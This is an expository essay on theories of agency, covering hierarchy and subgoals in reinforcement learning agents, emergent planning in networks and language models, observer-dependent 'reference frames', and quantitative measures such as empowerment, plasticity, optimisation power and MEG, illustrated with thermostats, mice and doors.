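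A claim about agency needs something like the narrower sense of hierarchy, in which one part directs another. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Although this suggests two levels, a rule that picks actions and something above it that revises the rule, one rule can do both jobs if its inputs include the past. Suppose a mouse always heads for the side with the better record of cheese so far. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, that side's record gets worse and the mouse starts heading for the other side, although the rule stays the same.

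If the mouse's memory counts as a higher level because it directs the legs, then a thermostat's sensor also counts, because it directs the switch. On that definition, the claim that agents have levels of control would mean little more than that their behaviour depends on something inside them.

### Why agents can't contain agents all the way down

If a world has finitely many parts and any agents at all, at least one agent contains no smaller agent. A company contains people, and perhaps people contain cells that are agents. If every agent had to contain a smaller one, each cell would need an agent inside it, that agent would need another, and so on. This can't continue forever, because some agent has the fewest parts (or ties for the fewest), and it can't contain an agent with fewer.

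One could answer the regress by supposing that matter is infinitely divisible and contains agents at every scale, but there is no evidence for this. One could also appeal to Lee and colleagues' theorem that their mathematical agents can always be split into subagents, but these subagents need not correspond to parts of anything. The regress does not rule out the weaker claim that complex agents usually contain simpler ones.

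Subgoals raise a similar problem. If an agent had to achieve a subgoal before it could achieve any goal, each subgoal would need its own subgoal, and the agent could never start. It must therefore be able to achieve some goals directly, such as closing its hand, and an agent with only goals like these would need no subgoals.

### Two flat agents

AlphaGo's move-proposing network, which Orseau and colleagues call "entirely reactive", plays Go well without searching ahead. Nobody programmed it to pursue intermediate goals such as securing a corner.

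The example has two weaknesses. With its parameters fixed, the network fails Kenton and colleagues' test, so some people would deny that it is an agent. It may also have developed subgoals during training that nobody has noticed.

The ideal planner that Orseau and colleagues use to define an agent avoids both problems. It gives each possible action *a*, after a history *h*, the value

*V*(*h*, *a*) = E[ *u* + γ × max over *a*′ of *V*(*h*′, *a*′) ]

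Here *u* is the immediate utility, *h*′ is the history after the action, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later utility less weight. The planner takes the action with the highest value. In a predictable world with three options at each of twelve steps, it could find that action by comparing all 3¹², or 531,441, sequences and taking the first action of the best one. The definition includes no subgoals or smaller agents. The planner can also adapt by using its history to update its beliefs about what its actions do.

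The most general version, AIXI, covers every environment that a computer program could describe, so no real computer can run it exactly. But an ordinary computer can run a planner of this type for a small grid, which is enough for a counterexample.

A flat agent does not even need to search. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a policy that makes a new decision at every step can be optimal when the agent sees everything relevant about the current state.

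Hierarchy can make an agent perform worse. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that divides a hierarchical learner's losses into two parts. One comes from choosing badly among the available routines while learning, and the other from the routines themselves, which may not allow the best behaviour. For example, a robot that can only choose between "go to the kitchen" and "go to the door" can't stop halfway to pick up a key. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, describes hierarchical learners as usually performing slightly worse in exchange for possible savings in time and memory.

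### The two watchmakers

Perhaps we should still expect hierarchy in practice. Simon's argument for this begins with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever a phone call interrupts one of them, his unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus adds all the parts one after another, so he can lose a nearly complete watch. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger group, and joins ten of those into a watch. This takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies, but an interruption makes him lose only the one he is working on.

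Suppose each watchmaker has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus then finishes about 4 in every 100,000 watches he starts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora finishes about nine in ten assemblies (0.99¹⁰). Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

That estimate is about twice as high as it should be, because it counts only five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts. Five is right for an interrupted attempt, but most of his attempts reach all ten parts. To add *n* parts without interruption, a watchmaker needs on average (0.99^−*n* − 1) / 0.01 additions, including the wasted ones. Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million additions, and Hora needs 111 × 10.6, or about 1,170. The ratio is about 2,000, which is still more than enough for Simon's argument.

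Simon applied the argument to evolution. Stable combinations of parts can last long enough to become parts of something larger, and this process needs no foresight. He concluded that hierarchies are common among complex things because they "are the ones that have the time to evolve".

Hora's advantage depends on how often interruptions occur. If the chance of an interruption at each addition were 1 in 10,000, Tempus would need about 1,050 additions per watch and Hora about 1,110, because Hora also has to join his groups together. For a watch with only ten parts, their methods would be the same. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect hierarchy in the simplest agents. It also explains only why things have parts within parts. Hora's groups of ten don't control one another or pursue anything, and Simon applied the argument to molecules and empires as well as organisms.

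### What subgoals save

Simon made a similar argument about solving problems. Suppose a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, they can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 10 × 50 = 500 attempts. The clicks help because they reveal partial progress.

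Subgoals can save a planner work in much the same way. With three options at each of twelve steps, the planner compares 3¹² = 531,441 sequences in a single search of depth 12. If it knows where a good route will be after four steps and after eight, it can run three searches of depth 4 instead and compare only 3 × 3⁴ = 243 sequences. If it has ten candidates for each of those two places and searches from all of them, it still compares only 81 + 810 + 810 = 1,701 sequences.

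The saving depends on having good candidate subgoals. If none of them lies on the best route, the planner will miss that route, and if none lies on any route to the goal, it will fail. Choosing good subgoals therefore requires knowledge about the problem, which the agent has to get from somewhere.

### Why hierarchy helps learning systems

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, researchers can train flat and hierarchical agents on the same task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a flat agent chooses its next basic action, while a hierarchical one chooses a skill or subgoal and leaves a lower level to carry it out. Flat agents tend to fail when rewards are rare and far away. Hierarchical agents fail when the subgoals are bad or the lower level is poorly trained.

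Nachum and colleagues investigated why hierarchy helps. In their four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks. In the best hierarchical design, a higher-level policy chose a new target position every ten steps, and a lower-level policy moved the joints to reach it. The hierarchical agents performed well, while agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

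The researchers then trained a flat "shadow" agent, taking 30 per cent of its training experience from the hierarchical agent. When it learned from rewards summed over several steps, it did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. A flat policy could therefore learn the behaviour from good examples and carry it out, but had trouble discovering it.

Nachum and colleagues tried two simpler ways of exploring. The first switched at random between a policy that sought reward and one that headed for random places. The second switched among five reward-seeking policies. Each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Hierarchy seems to have helped mainly by improving exploration, since a robot that keeps heading for one place covers more ground than one that jerks its joints at random. Nachum and colleagues warned that other tasks and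 kinds of hierarchy might give different results.

More recent work shows that exploration can't be the whole explanation. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) studied agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour, without exploring. On one maze task, a hierarchical method succeeded 90 per cent of the time and a comparable flat method 16 per cent. One reason for the gap is that such records contain many good examples of reaching nearby places but few of reaching distant ones.

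Zhou and Kao then trained a flat policy to choose the actions that a policy aiming at nearby subgoals would choose. Across 20 datasets, it matched or beat the earlier methods, including the hierarchical one. The trained agent doesn't need to choose subgoals when it acts, so a structure that helps an agent learn a skill need not remain part of the agent.

Long tasks provide the best evidence that flat learners have a practical problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot behaviour. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the hardest, which involved moving many cubes. Models up to 35 times larger didn't solve the problem. Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. Two of the four methods estimate the value of each step from the estimated value of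 the next, so errors build up over a long task.

Shortening this chain of estimates helped a great deal. A higher level that chooses subgoals is one way to shorten it, but Park and colleagues also got large improvements without a hierarchy, by having a flat agent learn from the rewards of many steps at once.

Matthews and colleagues tested a hierarchical agent on NetHack, a dungeon game in which a winning human game takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns. The higher level chose how much weight to give to five aims, such as exploring, eating and gaining experience, and the lower level acted according to those weights. After 40 billion steps of training, this agent outperformed the flat ones. But making the higher level give more weight to distant rewards had little effect. Even when it gave almost no weight to rewards 1,000 steps away, the agent outperformed a flat agent that gave them about 60 per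 cent of their full weight. Matthews and colleagues therefore suggest that the benefit came from exploration rather than long-term reasoning. They add that flat methods are still by far the most common for agents that learn by interacting with their environment.

Hierarchy has also helped in recent work on robots and planning. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compared robots with and without a separate planning model to direct their movements. Over five trials, the best hierarchical system correctly placed 12 of 15 fruits, a simpler hierarchical system placed 9, and the flat system, which had no planner, placed 3. In *H-JEPA* (2026), planning over several timescales raised average success in all four test environments, and giving each level its own representation of the world helped further in some of them. These benefits are large, but the flat robot still placed three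 fruits correctly, so it was already an agent without the planner, though a less capable one.

### Plans inside trained networks

If subgoals are useful, a network might develop them without being designed to. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network had no built-in planner or model of the game. A simple classifier could use the network's internal state to predict which way the network would later push a box off each square. Together, these predictions formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked.

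To check that the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues altered its internal state to favour a longer path over a shorter one. The player then took the longer path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they altered, and boxes took the longer path in 56 to 81 per cent. Random alterations succeeded at most about a third of the time. This is strong evidence that the network planned, and its plan divided the puzzle into routes for separate boxes. It is weaker evidence of hierarchy, because the experiment did not identify a higher level that sets subgoals for a lower one.

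*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to subgoals. The researchers trained networks to predict the movements of simulated agents that visited coloured places in a particular order, without telling the networks where the agents were going. The networks still came to represent the place each agent was heading for, and the researchers could make a network steer toward a place of their choice by altering its middle layers.

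Kobayashi and colleagues then added a controller that learned to keep one such alteration in place for a while before switching to another. Its switches closely matched the agents' changes of subgoal. The controller learned to complete new and longer sequences when it was rewarded for doing so. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single movements failed, because the network had only about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a sequence by luck. But the researchers had built the tasks out of subgoals, and the training data came from agents that pursued them. The networks learned a hierarchy that was already in the data, and might not develop one from data without that structure.

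Language models give more mixed evidence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if it represents a later word and that representation both causes the model to write the word and shapes the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen found simple cases in the Qwen-3 models. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model they analysed this way (14 billion parameters) represented "accountant", which led it to write "an" rather than "a". When completing rhyming couplets, the larger models often represented the rhyme in advance but mostly did not shape the line to lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did both, writing a line about hunger that led naturally to "rabbit".

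Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break. They replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of cases in one model, Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the others, which relied on the last word of the first line instead. Finding information about a future word in a model's state is therefore not enough to show that the model has a plan. Planning increased with size in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, so the most capable models may plan much further ahead than these models do.

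A narrower claim about subgoals does hold for some agents. An agent with limited time and experience will usually benefit from subgoals if it faces long tasks that divide into parts, at least while it is learning. This pattern may look more common than it is, because researchers search networks for subgoals and routes they already know how to describe. Simon had a similar worry about complex systems in general. He wrote that if some are not hierarchical, they may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding".

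## Whether a verdict of agency depends on the observer's choices

A thermostat has a purpose according to the 1943 account of feedback. It fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, but passes if the system includes its designers. Abel and colleagues argue that such different verdicts on the same device are unavoidable, because any measurement of agency must be relative to a "reference frame", a set of choices the observer makes first.

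Abel and colleagues start from four conditions for agency, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues. They claim that an observer can't judge any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. A frame therefore contains four choices: where the boundary runs, which variables to use in tracing the source of an action, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Since a system must meet all four conditions to be an agent, they conclude that the verdict depends on these choices too.

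### The four choices

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may belong with the person or with the surroundings. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, gives a more exact example. When a program learns to play a video game, its programmers often shrink the screen image before the program's neural network processes it. One can count the shrinking as part of the player or the game.

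Where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment can change what an action is worth. In Jiang's smallest case, two situations are equally likely, and the only available action earns 1 point in one and 0 in the other. If the boundary is drawn so that the environment presents them as different inputs, the action is worth 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. If it is drawn so that they look the same by the time they cross it, they count as one situation, in which the action is worth 0.5. A standard formula guarantees an average score of at least 0.5 with the second boundary but only −0.5 with the first, even though the program behaves identically with both.

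The best policy can also change with the choice of inputs. Suppose a program has to guess coin tosses that a computer simulates with a pseudo-random number generator. If the program's inputs include the generator's internal state, the best policy guesses every toss correctly. If the program receives only the past tosses, it can do no better than chance.

One could object that a new boundary defines a new system, so the two verdicts are about different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this and say that their argument doesn't depend on boundaries alone.

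To illustrate the source of action, they compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall's movement comes from the ball and its operator. To show that such judgements depend on the observer, they cite Kenton and colleagues' procedure, whose results depend on the modeller's variables. This is weak support, because the procedure tests for adaptation, which is a separate condition from being the source of action. And if an agent appears in a detailed model but not in a sparser one, the sparser model may simply have left out something important.

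For goals, Abel and colleagues rely on Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng's result that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. An observer can also credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs some principle to separate such goals from meaningful ones, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary. But their examples show only that a principle is needed, not that the choice is arbitrary. Scientists also need a principle to prefer a smooth curve through their data to a jagged one, and few would call that preference arbitrary.

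In a 1963 paper, the engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. A trained Go-playing network, for example, changes its moves with the position but not its rule for choosing them. A theorem by Abel and others generalises this by showing that whether any policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour one treats as meaningful.

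### One thermostat in two frames

A thermostat turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. Two observers might agree that the system consists of the sensor and the switch, that the relevant variables are the temperature, the switch and the heater, and that a goal is any state that a device restores after a disturbance, and disagree only about what counts as adaptation. If the first observer counts any change in output that follows a change in input, the thermostat meets all four conditions for agency. If the second counts only a change in the rule that links input to output, the thermostat isn't an agent, because its rule stays the same.

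The verdict depends on the system as well as the frame. Neither observer would call the broken thermostat from the opening test cases an agent, because its output is the same whatever happens.

It is also doubtful that the two observers disagree about the thermostat. It changes its output but not its rule, whoever is observing it. Once the observers say which kind of change they mean by "adapting", they can only dispute the word. Abel and colleagues expect any definition of agency to require a frame. This is more plausible for boundaries and variables, which an observer must still choose even when the definition is precise. For goals and adaptation, a more precise definition could make the choice unnecessary.

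Abel and colleagues call their argument "purely philosophical" and give neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. They think the materials for both already exist, and that a boundary, for example, could be a Markov blanket. A proof would be useful because the last step of the argument, from the conditions depending on the frame to agency depending on it, isn't valid in general. Suppose a stone has a goal in some frames and adapts in others, but never does both in the same frame. Both conditions then depend on the frame, but the stone is never an agent. To show that the verdict on a system varies, one needs a permissible frame in which the system meets all four conditions and another in which it doesn't. The thermostat provides such a pair if both observers' frames are permissible. That example doesn't settle whether the verdict on a person also varies between reasonable frames.

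### Relative but still objective

Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. Part of their concern is ethical. They want a way to assess unfamiliar systems, such as living nerve cells that researchers grow to process information, and an assessment that changed with the observer would be little help. But their own classification has a similar problem, because a thermostat's class depends on what the modeller treats as its state and what as its rule.

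A defender of frames can reply that velocity is relative too. If someone walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 20, their velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 21 relative to the platform. Both figures are objective, because everyone who measures from the same frame gets the same result.

Claims about agency can be objective in the same way once the observer states the frame. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) let the observer choose a "good set" of states the system should stay in, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. The system is a good regulator if there is some starting point from which it stays in the good set forever.

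Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat that heats below 20 lets the room cool to 19, heats it back to 20, and repeats this cycle. It is therefore a good regulator for the range from 19 to 25, but not for the range from 21 to 25, because the room always cools below 21 eventually. Once the observer has chosen a range, the thermostat and the room determine whether the thermostat is a good regulator for it.

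There is a rule for converting velocities between frames. Subtracting the train's velocity from 21 gives 1, and adding it back gives 21. Some quantities, such as the walker's speed relative to a seated passenger, are the same in every frame. Verdicts of agency have no conversion rule, so if you know that the thermostat is an agent in one frame, you still have to examine it again to find out whether it is an agent in the other.

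Jiang's example comes closest to having a conversion rule. If the action is worth 1 in one situation and 0 in the other, you can average these values to get 0.5, its value when the two situations look the same. But you can't recover the original values from the average, since 0.7 and 0.3 also average to 0.5.

Jiang also points out that the average score of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary. Anyone can run the program and count its points without deciding where the player ends. Jiang used this to rewrite the performance guarantee for a common learning method so that neither its assumptions nor its result depends on the boundary. So at least some of the dependence came from the theory, not the program. However, an average score doesn't measure agency, because a program that presses buttons at random also has one.

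A full description of a system, including how it would respond to every intervention, could partly replace the missing rule. Two observers who shared the description could work out the verdict in either frame. This answers Kagan and colleagues' worry that the verdict is only a matter of perspective, but it doesn't produce a single verdict that holds in every frame.

The comparison with velocity is also limited because frames in elementary mechanics differ only in how they move, whereas a frame for agency can include almost any choice. An observer could decide that only a change in the laws of physics counts as adaptation, and then nobody would be an agent. A theory of agency needs some way to exclude such frames.

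### Ways to narrow the choice

Abel and colleagues suggest using Dennett's intentional stance to choose frames, preferring those that predict or explain best. If we assume that a working thermostat has the goal of 20 degrees, we can predict that it will switch the heater on after someone opens a window. Assuming the same goal for the broken thermostat adds nothing to the prediction that its output will never change, so there is no reason to attribute the goal to it.

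Which frame is better can depend on what is being predicted. Someone predicting how a room will respond to an open window can safely treat the thermostat as adaptive, but an engineer about to replace the heater with a cooler needs to know that the thermostat's rule won't change. We can use predictive power to choose between these frames only if something else determines which predictions matter.

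Simplicity is another possible principle. It counts against a contrived boundary, such as one that includes the thermostat's sensor and a neighbour's doorbell. It is less useful for identifying goals because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, some trivial descriptions of what a system wants are among the simplest.

Biehl tries to find boundaries in a system's dynamics instead of choosing them. In this approach, each part of a genuine entity makes the other parts more probable, just as half an organism is much rarer than a whole one. Suppose two cells in a grid are each on half the time. If they were independent, both would be on 25 per cent of the time. If both are on 40 per cent of the time, that pattern is 1.6 times as probable as it would be if the cells were independent, so its score is log₂ 1.6, or 0.68 bits. For a larger pattern, Biehl calculates this score for every way of dividing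 it up and takes the lowest. A pattern that includes an unrelated part therefore can't score above zero.

Patterns can extend through time as well as space, which helps when moving objects collide, because methods that analyze one moment at a time may lose track of which object is which. The calculation is impractical for large systems without approximations, and Biehl's worked examples have only two variables. Soap bubbles also hold together in this way, so the score identifies only candidates for agency. The method finds the boundary, but someone still has to supply the variables.

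### Reading internal states as beliefs

Another way to narrow the choice is to require that a system's internal states change as beliefs should. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, though the beliefs may be trivial. The observer's choices affect which beliefs these are. If the observer considers only the thermostat's repeating cycle, the heater is off only at 20 degrees, so "off" can stand for the belief that the room is at 20. If the observer also considers rooms that start warmer, "off" can stand only for the belief that the room is somewhere from 20 to 25.

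Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give a probabilistic version of the requirement. The observer assigns to each internal state a set of probabilities for something hidden outside the system. When an input moves the system to a new state, the probabilities assigned to that state must be those that Bayes' rule gives from the old probabilities and the input.

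One of their examples is a counter that goes up by 1 for one kind of input and down by 1 for another. Call the inputs heads and tails, and suppose the counter is working out which of two coins someone is tossing. Coin H lands heads 75 per cent of the time, and coin T lands heads 25 per cent of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of coin H, and each tail divides them by three. If a count of 0 stands for even odds, a count of *k* must stand for

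*P*(coin H) = 3^*k* / (1 + 3^*k*)

Counts of 0, 1 and 2 therefore stand for probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 9/10. To check one step, suppose the count is 1 and the next toss is heads. Bayes' rule gives

(3/4 × 3/4) / (3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4) = 9/10

which is the probability for a count of 2. If the toss is tails instead, the probability falls to 1/2, as it should for a count of 0.

Some devices fail this test, such as a counter that goes up by 1 for heads but returns to 0 for tails. After two heads and a tail, the probability of coin H should be 3/4, but the counter is back in the state that stands for 1/2. No observer can therefore interpret it as tracking these two coins in this way.

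The original counter passes, but more than one interpretation fits it. If the coins land heads 90 and 10 per cent of the time, a count of *k* can stand for a probability of 9^*k* / (1 + 9^*k*), so a count of 1 stands for 9/10 instead of 3/4. Nothing inside the counter favours either interpretation, though Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that something outside it, such as its designer's intention, might. The beliefs also don't have to be true. The counter would work the same way if it were fed strictly alternating heads and tails, which neither coin would be likely to produce.

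The test is also very sensitive to noise. If every input has some chance, however small, of moving a system from any state to any other, the only beliefs that fit are trivial ones, which are the same in every state. A counter that electrical noise could set to any value once in a billion tosses would have no informative interpretation, although it would nearly always behave like the original. A practical test would have to accept updates that are roughly right, and someone would have to decide how rough they could be.

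A counter that only tracks coins has no goal. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* adds a goal by having the observer specify rewards as well as beliefs. Each state must then produce the best action given those rewards and beliefs. If the counter names coin H when the count is positive and coin T when it is negative, its behaviour fits the goal of naming the right coin.

Suppose someone reverses the device's wiring. An observer could interpret it as trying to name the wrong coin, or as trying to name the right one while mistakenly believing that coin H usually lands tails. Both interpretations pass the test. The requirement limits which beliefs and goals an observer can combine, but it doesn't determine the beliefs or the goals.

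McGregor and colleagues interpret behaviour without looking at internal states, and find that the correct way to update beliefs can depend on the goal. In their framework, the system only needs to succeed once. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first move and ending up in situation X. Otherwise it fails and ends up in situation Y. It can't tell X from Y, and any next move works in only one of them. It should choose the move that works in Y, because in X it has already succeeded.

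An observer who forgot this would conclude that the system thinks it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely. McGregor and colleagues therefore update the system's supposed beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded. They also show that ordinary updating works if the observer redescribes the goal so that success can happen only once. So an observer has to attribute a goal to a system before checking whether it updates its beliefs correctly, even though the choice of goal is one of the choices the check was meant to narrow.

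## Whether degrees of agency fit on one scale

A person seems to be more of an agent than a cat, and a cat more than a thermostat. Turning this impression into a scale requires a measure, and the measures researchers have proposed sometimes rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

### What a measure has to deliver

A good measure of agency would give a system a score of zero exactly when it has no agency. It would rank systems by how much agency they have, and a given score would mean the same thing for a bacterium as for a chess program. The score would not depend on arbitrary units, so counting a firm's profits in cents instead of dollars would not change it.

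Saying that one system has twice the agency of another requires more than ranking them. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is warmer than one at 10, but it is not twice as hot, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at the lowest possible temperature, the warmer day is about 3.5 per cent hotter.

A meaningful zero is not enough to make ratios between scores meaningful. Suppose three systems do something that would happen by chance one time in two, one time in four and one time in eight. Their scores in bits are 1, 2 and 3, so the third has three times the score of the first. If we score them by the inverse of the probability instead, they get 2, 4 and 8, and the third has four times the score of the first. The ranking is the same either way. The best reason to use bits is that scores for independent tasks add up, but this is about how tasks combine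 and doesn't show that each extra bit is the same amount of agency.

### Empowerment and plasticity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control a system has over what it will later observe. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give their definition for a sequence of *n* actions followed by an observation *O*_n:

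empowerment = max over *p*(*A*₁, …, *A*_n) of *I*(*A*₁, …, *A*_n ; *O*_n)

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If the actions fully determine the observation, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the system could bring about. A mouse facing eight doors that lead to eight different rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If four of the doors lead to the same corridor, the mouse can reach only five places, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

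Empowerment also depends on the mouse's senses. If the mouse notices only whether it is in the one room of the eight that always has cheese, its empowerment is 1 bit. If it notices nothing, its empowerment is zero, even though it can still enter any room.

The definition of empowerment doesn't include a goal or what the mouse does. Capdepuy, who later extended the definition to systems that respond to feedback, stressed that empowerment measures potential and leaves out the system's actual controller. For example, a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, whoever is driving.

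Abel and colleagues argue that an agent must also be open to influence, which they call plasticity. Plasticity measures, again in bits, how much information flows from the agent's observations to its later actions. A machine that always does the same thing or follows a fixed timetable has none. The definition takes the maximum over a chosen set of environments, which can contain just one if the aim is to learn how the agent responds there.

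Their main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. Formally, an agent maps a history of observations and actions to an action, and an environment maps such a history to an observation, so the two are the same kind of object with actions and observations swapped. When two people play poker, for example, each player's influence on the other equals the other's openness to influence.

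They also prove that an agent can't maximise plasticity and empowerment over the same period. In their example, a mouse moves along a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room, the lever does nothing and the light is on or off at random. In the last room, the lever controls the light completely. The mouse's plasticity is highest in the first room, where it can learn the most from the light, and its empowerment is highest in the last. It can still move between the two rooms, so it can have high plasticity at one time and high empowerment at another.

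Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. This criterion would exclude the broken thermostat but count the working one as an agent, so it is a low bar.

It also matters whether empowerment describes what an agent could do or what it does. Abel and colleagues show that a deterministic environment gives every agent zero plasticity, because the environment could not have behaved differently. They also show that plasticity and empowerment mirror each other, so an agent that follows a deterministic rule has zero empowerment if we measure only its actual behaviour. A mouse that always went straight to the cheese would then not count as an agent. Taking the maximum over all the ways the mouse could behave solves this problem, but the result then mostly describes the mouse's situation.

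### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from results instead of options. His measure requires an ordering of outcomes from worst to best and a way to count them, or a probability for each. One finds the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then takes a logarithm:

optimisation power = log₂ (1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

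If a system achieves the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes, the share is one quarter and the score is 2 bits.

The probabilities are supposed to describe what would happen without the system. If a robot tidies a room that would otherwise have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy, it scores 11 bits. If the owner has a flatmate who would have tidied the room half the time, the robot scores 1 bit for the same work.

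This baseline can be hard to specify. An essay quoted in the discussion of *Optimisation Measures* considers a friend who drives someone to the airport. The passenger expects to reach the airport because the friend is driving, so comparing the route with random turns at every junction would measure the friend's optimisation power against something the passenger doesn't expect. To set the baseline, one has to imagine the friend's agency removed and everything else unchanged, which requires already knowing where the agent is.

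Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised other difficulties. One reader compared two tasks that each involve producing ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same, which leaves only two acceptable sequences and gives a score of 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form a pleasant song when played as a music file. Many more sequences would do, so the score is lower, but the song seems much harder to produce. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it, and that someone trying sequences blindly would find it harder than the song.

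This reply is fair, but it means the measure tracks how rare a result is, not how much ability it takes to achieve. Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads. The AI vaporises the coin and builds a vast power supply to keep checking that the coin is gone, yet it scores about 1 bit, the same as someone who turns the coin over by hand. A third reader pointed out that knowing the password to a huge abandoned bank account would give a fool more optimisation power than Einstein had.

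### Eight doors

A single task shows how far the measures can differ. A mouse faces eight doors, each leading to a different room, and can tell the rooms apart. Someone puts cheese behind one door at random and switches on a light above that door. The mouse chooses one door. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. The baseline for optimisation power is a random choice. If several doors suit a mouse equally well, it picks one of them at random.

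The table gives each score in bits, with MEG measured toward getting cheese and optimisation power averaged over many tries.

| Mouse | MEG | Optimisation power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Right half the time | 0.60 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Random | 0 | 0.375 | 3 |
| Always wrong | 0.19 | 0 | 3 |
| Always right, with cheese behind four doors | 1 | 1 | 3 |

MEG compares the best prediction from a goal with a uniform guess, which gives every door a probability of 1/8. The best prediction gives the perfect mouse's choice a probability of 1, so its score is log₂ 1 − log₂ (1/8), or 3 bits. For the mouse that is right half the time, the best prediction gives the lit door 1/2 and each of the others 1/14. The average log₂ probability of the mouse's choice is then −2.40, which is 0.60 better than the uniform guess's −3. The random mouse scores zero, as any uniformly random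 policy does. For the mouse that is always wrong, the best prediction gives each unlit door 1/7, so the score is log₂ (8/7), or 0.19. With cheese behind four doors, the best prediction gives each of them 1/4, twice the uniform guess's probability, so the score is 1 bit.

Optimisation power scores finding the only piece of cheese at 3 bits, because 1 in 8 choices succeeds. A miss scores 0, since every outcome is at least as good as a miss. The mouse's average score is therefore 3 bits times its success rate, which is 3 bits for the perfect mouse, 1.5 for the one that is right half the time, 3/8 for the random one and 0 for the one that is always wrong. When four doors hold cheese, half of all choices succeed, so a success scores only 1 bit.

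Empowerment is 3 bits throughout, because every mouse could reach any of eight distinguishable rooms.

MEG and optimisation power rank the random mouse and the one that is always wrong in opposite orders. MEG is the better measure for finding out whether the light affects the mouse's choice. A random mouse would miss the cheese 20 times in a row only about 7 per cent of the time, so 20 misses are about 3.9 bits of evidence that the mouse is avoiding it. Someone who cares only whether the mouse gets cheese has no reason to rank the mouse that is always wrong above the random one. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of adding a minus sign to MEG for doing worse than chance, which would make it rank the two mice as optimisation power does.

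Even when the measures rank agents in the same order, they give different distances between them. The mouse that is right half the time has half the perfect mouse's optimisation power but only a fifth of its MEG. Neither ratio is wrong, so "half as much agency" has no meaning here until someone chooses a measure.

In the last row, MEG drops because the task is easier, as it did when the goal in CliffWorld grew wider. Optimisation power also drops. Neither measure can distinguish a weak agent from a strong one with an easy task.

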